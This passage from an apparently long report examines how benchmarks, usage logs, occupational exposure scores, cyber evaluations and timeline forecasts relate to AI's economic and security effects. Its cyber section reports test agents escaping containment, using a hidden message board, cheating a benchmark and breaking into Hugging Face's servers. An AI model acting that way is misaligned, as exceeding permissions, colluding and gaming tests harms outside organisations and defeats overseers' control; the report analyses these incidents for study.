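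The weakness of such data is that users choose the tasks. Suppose a system can complete 90% of one-hour tasks and 30% of ten-hour tasks. Experienced users learn which ten-hour tasks suit it and bring only those, and it completes 80% of them. The success rate in the logs would then fall from 90% to 80% as tasks get longer, while the rate across all tasks falls from 90% to 30%. Users also split long projects into pieces and correct mistakes, so the logs measure a person and an AI system working together.

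Selection can also hide progress, because people try harder tasks when a better model comes out, and the success rate may stay the same. An AI judge that reads only the conversation can't tell whether the code ran or the contract held up afterwards. Usage logs are therefore better evidence of what people choose to delegate than of a system's limits. A company could reduce these problems by giving a random sample of its users' requests to several models and checking the results later.

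Case studies can follow a system further into use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which good test results did not lead to good outcomes. In some, the test measured the wrong thing. For example, code generators that did well on programming tests introduced security flaws in about 40% of their solutions. In others, the test ended too early, as when students finished exercises faster with AI but learned no more. In others still, an average hid failures for particular groups or places.

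A widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alarms for 18% of patients, although it had done well in its developer's own validation. Like several other cases in the collection, the system was not generative AI, so its results are weak evidence about chatbots or agents.

The collection also can't show how often benchmarks mislead, because Mondal and Bhardwaj looked for failures. They could have found 28 failures whether benchmarks predict well in 90% of deployments or in 10%. To measure how well benchmarks predict outcomes, researchers would need to select deployments before knowing the results, including some with low-scoring systems. The cases are more helpful for deciding what to record in such a study, for example results months later and results for each group of users.

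### Whether adoption sets the pace

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that adoption, rather than capability, determines how quickly AI changes the economy. Developers have to turn a better model into a product, and organisations have to change their procedures and rules before they benefit from it. As with electricity, this can take decades. If the argument is right, a jump in test scores would have little effect on productivity for years.

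US survey data give the argument some support. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, about 0.7 percentage points a month, half of US businesses would be using AI in late 2029. The share was higher among firms with at least 250 employees, averaging 40.7% over six surveys, as Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened its question from AI use in producing goods and services to use in any business function, so the jump between the old series and the new one can't be read as growth.

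Other surveys from the same months report very different levels of adoption. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September, but that figure appears to come from customers of the payments company Ramp, who are not a random sample of firms. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme and found that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. The same forecast of "adoption" could therefore match one survey and miss another by 60 percentage points, so only changes within one series are worth comparing with capability.

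Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the gap between using AI and integrating it if firms buy tools first and reorganise later. But The Tribune reports that 74% of the owners who used AI named greater efficiency and time savings as a major benefit. Some gains therefore seem to come before full integration, though the owners were judging their own businesses.

The growth in revenue is harder to reconcile with slow diffusion. While the Census share rose by a factor of 1.4, Anthropic's run rate rose about eightfold, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $71 billion in September. The retention figure above explains much of this difference, since revenue can multiply without many new customers if existing ones spend nine times as much. Software companies already had the files, automatic tests and review procedures that agents need. Narayanan and Kapoor's account seems right for the typical business,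 but it would have been a poor guide to the firms that now do most of the spending.

AI revenue has grown quickly but is still small compared with the whole economy. You and Bye estimate the market for generative AI at close to $200 billion a year, around a thousandth of world output. They also point out that revenue can grow because models improve or because more people use existing ones, and that these two kinds of growth will develop differently. If models stopped improving, sales would probably keep growing for a while as more firms learned to use them, and then level off.

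The best way to separate these causes is to follow people who already use AI through the release of a new model, because any sudden change in their work is unlikely to come from AI spreading to new customers. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect of coding tools on programmers' activity rose around the dates of major model launches, which suggests that capability drives how much committed users do with AI. They did not report the same pattern for finished software, and no comparable study has followed accountants, teachers or nurses.

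## Occupational exposure scores and employment

Forecasts of how AI will affect accountants, teachers and nurses usually start from an exposure score, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. Exposure scores compare occupations, unlike benchmarks, which compare AI systems on the same tasks. For most exposure scores, people or AI models read descriptions of jobs and judge what AI could do, without testing any AI system on the work.

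Researchers can avoid the shared-trend problem by comparing exposure scores with employment across occupations over the same months. But exposed occupations also differ from others in many ways that could affect hiring, such as education and pay.

### How researchers build the scores

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) started from ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling. They surveyed people online about how closely each application relates to each of 52 human abilities, such as written comprehension. The O*NET database records how much each occupation relies on each ability. An occupation gets a high score if it relies on abilities that are closely related to the AI applications.

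Eloundou and colleagues, in a 2023 paper led by OpenAI researchers, had human raters and GPT-4 rate tasks instead of abilities. A task is exposed if a language model would at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, *AI Exposure Scores*, 2026). Employment studies most often use the version called β, which gives full weight to tasks where the model alone would save that much time and half weight to tasks where it would also need extra software. The table shows β for a bookkeeping clerk, calculated from invented ratings.

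| Rating | Example | Share of tasks | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed with a language model alone | Write payment reminders | 30% | 1 | 0.30 |
| Exposed with extra software | Match bank statements to the accounts | 40% | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Not exposed | Collect missing receipts from colleagues | 30% | 0 | 0 |

The clerk's score of 0.50 does not mean that AI could do half the job. If every task takes equally long, halving the time on the first group saves 15% of the clerk's week, and halving it on the first two groups saves 35%. The method counts tasks regardless of how long they take, so the score would be the same if payment reminders and similar tasks took only an hour a week. It also gives a task that AI could do entirely the same credit as one whose time AI could only just halve.

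Exposure scores depend heavily on the rater. Lund and colleagues cite a study by Yin and colleagues in which three newer AI models applied Eloundou's rules, and their average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The widely quoted estimate that 19% of US workers have at least half their tasks exposed is therefore sensitive to the choice of rater. Rankings of occupations may be less so. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used three AI models to rate nearly 18,000 tasks by how well AI could learn them through reinforcement learning. The models' rankings of occupations were similar overall, though they sometimes differed on individual occupations. Employment studies mostly use rankings, so the choice of rater should affect their results less.

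Newer scores are based on records of how people use AI, such as the conversations behind Anthropic's Economic Index. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compared Anthropic's observed exposure with the Eloundou scores across 756 groups of occupations and found a rank correlation of 0.70. The 2023 judgements behind the Eloundou scores were therefore a fair guide to later use, at least among Anthropic's customers.

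### The OECD's scales of human ability

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI itself in its AI Capability Indicators (2025), using nine scales for human abilities such as language, social interaction and creativity. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved to performance that matches every aspect of the human ability. AI's rating is the highest level at which the best systems are reliable. Thirty computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop the scales. Experts use their own judgement for abilities that lack good tests, such as social interaction and creativity.

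The OECD chose abilities because there are few, compared with thousands of work tasks, and because most tasks need several at once. Separate scales could show, for instance, that AI has the language skills for a receptionist's job but not the social skills, a difference that a single exposure score would hide.

The indicators are less suitable for predicting year-to-year changes in employment. The current ratings date from November 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, and the record ECI has risen by over 20 points since then. Each scale has only five levels, so a rating may also stay the same for years while AI gradually becomes more useful to employers. The OECD says the indicators show where AI could technically do key tasks, and do not predict whether it will replace workers.

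### The Canaries study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first released in August 2025, is the best-known test of exposure scores against employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated it a year later using records from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026. Their main sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, from a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou score and compared workers in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three.

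After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed jobs and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 is 0.81). Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay changed little.

Older workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. A forecast of widespread job losses based on exposure scores would have been wrong. The scores were informative mainly about the youngest workers, who make up less than a tenth of the sample.

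The finding has held up on new data. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, and it widened over the next eleven months. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but another lasting change in the job market could also have widened the gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of the alternatives by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while adjusting for other differences. The table shows the results for 22- to 25-year-olds at firms that have been in the data since 2018, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

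| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

The education result is hard to interpret. Language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. But if demand for graduates fell for some other reason, such as lost learning during the pandemic, the adjustment removes a bias.

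Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was also changing relative to the least exposed jobs before ChatGPT. It rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, which leaves about 17 points to explain.

The gap may be this large only among ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths grew by only 2 points between 2022 and 2024, with an interval that includes zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differ most on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the disagreement. The evidence is therefore stronger for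 office industries than for the whole economy.

### Remote work as an alternative explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that studies like this one may mistake the effect of remote work for that of AI. Junior staff need supervision and learn from colleagues, and both are harder at a distance, so firms that work remotely may prefer experienced people. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the ones AI can assist. The Eloundou score has a rank correlation of 0.77 with a measure of remote work, higher than its 0.70 correlation with observed use of Claude, although the two comparisons cover somewhat different sets of occupations.

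Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires from résumés and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They compared occupations more and less exposed to AI and to remote work, before and after the two spread. When they considered each kind of exposure separately, an increase of two standard deviations predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

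The timing also favours remote work as an explanation. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. AI could still have contributed later, especially as the gap in the ADP data was still widening in 2026. Deming's title suggests that the two causes could also work together, if remote work turned junior jobs into written, separable tasks that AI could then take over.

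Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The two teams define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by position and work history, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Occupations that score high on either AI exposure or suitability for remote work, and low on the other, should be the most informative. Bank tellers and receptionists, for example, have fairly high AI exposure but cannot work from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even among jobs that cannot be done from home, young workers' employment grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. This is evidence that remote work is not the whole explanation, though some of these jobs, such as bank teller, had been shrinking for years before ChatGPT.

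### Unemployment among recent graduates

New graduates had an unemployment rate of 5.7% in June 2026, compared with 4.1% for all workers, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). This gap is consistent with AI closing off entry-level office jobs. But unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young people without degrees, and EPI's *Class of 2026* takes this as a sign that AI is probably not the cause.

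In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for a jump in unemployment in the summer of 2026, when a new class was looking for work and AI use was more widespread than in any earlier year. Using the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, they compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers or rise significantly relative to either group. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They did find some evidence of higher unemployment where remote work was more available.

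This result is compatible with the Canaries study, because the two measure different things. In the ADP data, the more exposed jobs made up about 57% of young workers' employment in 2022. An 11% fall in those jobs and a 10% rise in the others leave total employment for the age group only about 2% lower. A graduate who takes a job in a shop instead of a marketing department is worse off but is not counted as unemployed.

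Comparing unemployment by occupation has a different limitation. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) found that graduates' unemployment rose by 0.55 percentage points in more exposed occupations, while the fall in employment was among young workers without degrees. The household survey assigns unemployed people to their last occupation, so graduates who have never had a job have no exposure score, although a slowdown in hiring would affect them most.

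### Whether different scores give the same answer

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other scores, including Felten's and one based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13% on all five. Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, also used five measures, and looked at unemployment and other outcomes, such as switching jobs and leaving the labour force. Their report, *All Quiet on the AI Front*, found no clear signs of disruption. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this consistent with their own result for workers of all ages. The choice of workers and outcomes therefore seems to matter more than the choice of score.

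Agreement between exposure scores is weak evidence that AI caused a change in employment, because the scores rank occupations in similar ways. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.83 between Felten's index and a score based on language models. If most scores rank computer-based office work highest, they will correlate with any change in office employment, whatever its cause.

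Older scores agree much less. Lund and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Frank, Ahn and Moro that found weak and sometimes negative correlations among a decade of exposure measures. This disagreement is unsurprising because some of these scores predate language models and were about other technologies. No single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a weighted combination of five explained 29.8% of the variation between occupations. Predicting unemployment in later years would be a harder test of the combination.

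### What an exposure score leaves out

Exposure scores have no dates attached, so they cannot predict when AI will become good enough for employers to change their hiring. The Eloundou scores, for example, are the same for 2023 and 2026. Researchers have to choose the timing themselves, and they usually assume that any effect starts with ChatGPT. The economist Jed Kolko, quoted by Good Morning America, calls the research "collectively inconclusive" and of limited predictive value, partly because the jobs at risk will change as the technology does. Researchers can address this by re-rating occupations as AI improves, as Dominski and Lee do for five stages of capability, from narrow machine learning to agents. Direct ratings of AI's work on O*NET tasks, like those in the MIT study, could also show when AI became able to do those tasks.

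The scores also do not distinguish replacing workers from assisting them. Anthropic's usage data do, because they separate conversations in which people hand a task over to Claude from those in which they work through it with Claude. In a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the type of use predicted young workers' employment better than the amount of use. When handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common in an occupation, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. Assistance and total use had no clear relation to young workers' employment.

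An exposure score does not measure how much more work customers will buy when it gets cheaper. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to prepare a company's accounts by 30%. Total hours fall by 16% if lower prices lead customers to buy 20% more of this work, but rise by 40% if customers buy twice as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both outcomes in freelance work, where demand for writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%.

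## Cyber capability tests and the security incidents of 2026

Researchers first reported the gap in young people's employment almost three years after ChatGPT's release. In computer security, AI agents broke into real systems within months of the first tests in which a model took over a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, produced two of the main measures.

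### AISI's two measures

The first is a time horizon for cyber tasks, which works like METR's time horizon but requires an 80% success rate. The tasks are to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained target systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. To keep results comparable over time, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

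In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The first rate would multiply the horizon by 2.8 in a year, and the second by 5.9. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months no matter which single model was left out. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted.

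It is unclear how much better, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

The second measure is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts.

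The simulation is easier than an attack on a well-run company. The model starts with access to a network that nobody defends, and it faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access.

OpenAI also grades its own models' cyber abilities to help decide what safeguards they need. The top two grades are High and, above it, Critical. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High at launch, as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra became the company's first Critical model on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The table lists these results alongside the main incidents.

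| Date | Test result or classification | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AISI estimates a doubling time of 8 months | |
| February 2026 | AISI's internal estimate falls to 4.7 months; OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | |
| April 2026 | A model completes the 32-step attack for the first time | Earliest evaluations in which Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations |
| May 2026 | AISI reports two models above trend | OpenAI's agents reach the internet without permission |
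| July 2026 | | Hugging Face breach |
| September 2026 | OpenAI classifies GPT-6 Astra as Critical | AI-assisted attacks in the UK begin a marked rise |

### Break-ins by the laboratories' own agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for a way to pass ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a system has to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unapproved message board.

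The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

Other laboratories have had similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

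### Whether the tests predicted the harm

The timing supports the claim that the capability tests gave early warning of the incidents. OpenAI treated a model as High in cyber capability two months before a model took over AISI's simulated network. Three months after that takeover, OpenAI's agents took control of parts of a real network. In May, AISI also warned that growing cyber capability could bring tangible risks for UK organisations in the coming months.

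But this warning gave no rate or size of harm that could be checked against events. AISI had tested what models could do when told to attack, but nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The Critical classification came seven weeks after the breach and concerned a different model, so it did not predict the breach either. Even a specialist who helped investigate the incident titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

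The breach also depended on faulty containment and on how OpenAI ran the evaluation, neither of which a capability score measures. An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI was also running the models with weaker safeguards than its public products have.

However, containment depends partly on capability. OpenAI's agents escaped by finding security flaws, the skill that cyber benchmarks are meant to measure. A much weaker model would probably have stayed inside the same test environment. Human error may have mattered more at Anthropic, where the evaluations were misconfigured.

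A capability score also doesn't measure what an agent tends to do with its abilities. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. An equally skilled model that gave up on impossible tasks might never have left its test environment. OpenAI found that training may have made the problem worse, because agents had sometimes earned rewards after probing off-limits systems.

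The agents' aim was narrow. A Hugging Face employee who studied the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Most of the agents already had the answers to their tasks by cheating. Many continued because they thought the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers, which OpenAI's version did not do. Such cheating also makes the benchmark's score unreliable. An ExploitGym result from these runs would have been a poor measure of the agents' skill at the set tasks, even though the breach showed that they were highly skilled.

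According to The Decoder, METR says investigators of an incident like this should find out, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Two models with equal benchmark scores could differ on all three.

The tests probably understated the danger in one respect. AISI's horizon measures what one agent can do with a fixed budget, but the agents in the breach shared their discoveries, and the ones that drove the breach used an unusually large amount of computation. In AISI's simulated attack, results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

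Like Mondal and Bhardwaj's collection of failed deployments, these cases do not show how often capable models cause harm. To measure that, researchers would need to count all comparable cyber evaluations, including those without incidents, and compare stronger and weaker models tested in the same months.

The tests are more useful for ruling out harm than for predicting it. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face was very unlikely then, even if laboratories contained their models carelessly. Once models had the ability, the timing of a breach depended on how laboratories trained and contained them.

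### Why harm can follow capability quickly

A business that buys AI has to change its procedures before it gains much, and that can take years. The Hugging Face breach required no adoption, since the main model involved had no customers. Criminals have to adopt AI, but they don't need to persuade regulators or clients or redesign a large organisation.

Attackers also need far less reliability than employers do. If a system can break into only 1% of the networks it tries, an attacker who tries 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300), assuming the attempts are independent. An employer would have no use for a bookkeeping system that succeeded 1% of the time. Attackers can also switch to a new target after a failure, which helps them because repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same result, as METR's data showed.

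An 80% horizon is a poor guide to the hardest attack a system might carry out, because an attacker could benefit from a much lower success rate. If success falls with task length as it did in the earlier METR example, a system with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would complete a 17-hour task one time in ten. AISI has too few long tasks to show whether success on cyber tasks follows that curve.

Even exploits that fail can do damage. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online after developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP in October 2026. Security staff still had to check each one.

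Defenders, like ordinary businesses, have to replace old systems and install updates without interrupting their work, so the slow adoption that delays productivity gains can also increase the harm from attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

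The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* reports that when an American company agreed to pay a ransom, the criminals replied that they were too busy and would return when they had capacity. Faster break-ins had apparently created a bottleneck in the slower parts of their work, much as faster coding did in code review at software companies.

### Attacks since the autumn of 2026

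The NCSC said in November that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its yearly figures stop at the end of August, so they don't measure this rise. In that year, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*.

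The best figures for October come from a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, which The Business Times published. Seven of the firms compared their October incidents or attacks with those of a year earlier.

| Firm | Change from October 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | +200% |
| Kroll | +72% |
| LevelBlue | +60% |
| Rapid7 | +41% |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | +27% |
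| Huntress | about 0% |
| Sophos | about 0% |

The median rise was 41%, reported by Rapid7, where volume had been climbing all year and the number of severe incidents stayed level. Other firms reported much larger increases in requests for help, such as a threefold rise at Wiz, but one victim may call several firms if the first is too busy. These firms also sell protection against attacks, so they benefit from alarm about AI. Still, some reported flat numbers, which suggests that not all of them were shaping their reports to increase sales.

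Counts of incidents can also miss most of the damage. Hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, and whatever part AI played, that one theft probably did more damage than many small intrusions combined.

It is harder to tell how much of the increase is due to AI. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 attacks with reported or suspected AI use in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI reportedly carried out part of the attack itself in 16% of the 2025 cases and 45% of the 2026 cases. But the database counts published reports, and journalists and security firms may have become more interested in such attacks.

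Help Net Security reports that Google counted 22 exploits of previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. The number of flaws made public, together with exploits, nearly doubled between January and August. Defenders also use AI to search for flaws, so disclosures could rise without any increase in attacks.

The capability of the best model may be the wrong measure for predicting the number of attacks. According to Martin, the NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with freely available attack software and either cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* notes that none of the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks in the year to August made a new class of attack possible. The number of attacks seems to depend more on how cheap and widely available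 moderate skill has become.

That can be measured by how far open models trail the best closed ones. AISI found that one open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Adding 4 to 7 months to April 2026 suggests that open models would match the first version of Claude Mythos Preview between August and November. The FBI dates attackers' use of one leading attack tool to August at the latest, and the NCSC dates the rise in attacks from September. The match is suggestive, but the calculation was made after the event, and many of these attacks may have required much less skill.

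According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Google said in mid-November that it expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, which means between February and May 2027. Events can test this prediction, but the test will be strict only if Google defines "sophisticated" in advance.

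## Forecasts of transformative change built on capability measures

A forecaster can estimate when a change will happen by choosing a measure of AI capability, extending its trend, and deciding what level would bring the change about. Google's prediction of autonomous attacks covers at most the next six months. The AI Futures Project uses the same approach to estimate when much larger changes will happen. It publishes its assumptions, so anyone can check how much the choice of measure affects the estimated date.

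In April 2025 the project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The project's current forecasts begin with the "automated coder", an AI so good at coding that a leading laboratory would rather lose all its human software engineers than lose it. Automated coders would not yet be transformative AI, but the project expects them to speed up AI research until AI matches the best human experts at almost all mental work. How fast society then changed would also depend on how quickly people and institutions adopted such AI.

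### Dating the automated coder from time horizons

The project's model describes progress as growth in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The hard part is estimating how much effective compute an automated coder would need. The original model estimated this from the trend in METR's time horizons. The forecasters chose the horizon they thought an automated coder would have and calculated the effective compute at which the trend would reach it.

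They now see two large weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will take as long as the one before. A good argument that doublings will eventually get faster is that an AI that could do any human task would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

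The table shows how much this matters for a system with a horizon of 16 hours whose next doubling takes four months.

| Each later doubling takes | Time to reach 8 working years (10 doublings) | Time to reach 260 working years (15 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 26 months | 32 months |
| The same time | 40 months | 60 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 64 months | 127 months |

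A small difference in length between successive doublings moves the later date by almost eight years, but is too small to notice in a few years of noisy data. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that the parameter controlling this difference in the AI Futures model can move the forecast date of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data for setting it.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents an alternative model with eight parameters instead of 33. The model predicts that AI will do nearly all AI research and development (R&D) in about 2032. Having fewer parameters makes it easier to inspect and less likely to fit noise, though someone still has to choose the parameter values.

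### Dating it from coding uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading laboratories. The forecasters now give uplift the most weight, mainly because they have a clearer idea of what uplift an automated coder would bring than of its time horizon or its developer's revenue. They also expect uplift to grow more nearly exponentially than time horizons do, but uplift is harder to measure.

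An uplift of 1 means no gain, so the authors track uplift minus 1. If this quantity doubles every T months, the time for uplift to grow from u to a target U is:

months = T × log2((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three authors, estimated current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the target at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If the count starts in August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The table varies his estimates one at a time.

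| Change | Time to automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | 44 months |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | 33 months |
| Current uplift is 4 | 13 months |
| Target is 32 | 25 months |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 42 months |

Raising the target from 20 to 32, as the project's full model implies, adds less than four months to the forecast, which supports the authors' preference for uplift. Today's uplift matters more, but the evidence on it is contradictory. The figure of 1.04 comes from METR's second trial with programmers, which probably underestimated the gain, while the figure of 4 is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff.

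The doubling time also comes largely from estimates by Anthropic's staff, whose figure for coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, or one doubling every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth.

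Kokotajlo accepts that staff probably exaggerate, but argues that this distorts the estimated level of uplift more than its doubling time. If staff always report three times the true gain, the true gain still grew twelvefold. Exaggeration would have to increase over time to produce a false trend. Even if true uplift rose only from 1.2 to 1.6, which would mean staff reported 1.25 times the true gain at first and five times the true gain seven months later, the true gain would still have doubled every 4.4 months. The argument is sound, but seven months of data are not enough to show whether growth will continue at this rate for another 21.

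### Whether agreement between the methods is evidence

Kokotajlo was struck that his estimates from time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for the automated coder. He had guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the results, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident.

Averaging forecasts from several methods reduces error more when the methods' errors are independent. Suppose three methods each have a typical error of 12 months. The average of their estimates would have a typical error of about seven months if the errors were independent, but about 11 months if they had a correlation of 0.8, so the second and third methods would add very little.

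A high correlation is likely for several reasons. The same person chose the inputs for all three methods, with the same general view of how close AI is to replacing programmers. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously confirmed their existing views, and one of them, Eli Lifland, saw results from the simple uplift model before he set his inputs. All three methods also use the same model of how effective compute grows, so an error there would shift every date in the same direction.

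The trends are also alike. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's data, calls it "a bit suspicious" that horizons, effective compute and AI companies' revenue were all growing about tenfold a year. Revenue is an especially flexible check because the forecaster has to guess how much a developer would earn when it built an automated coder. If revenue grows five- to sevenfold a year, as the authors expect, a target ten times higher delays the predicted date by 14 to 17 months. A better test of agreement would have different people set the inputs for each method without seeing one another's answers.

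### Measuring the automation of AI research

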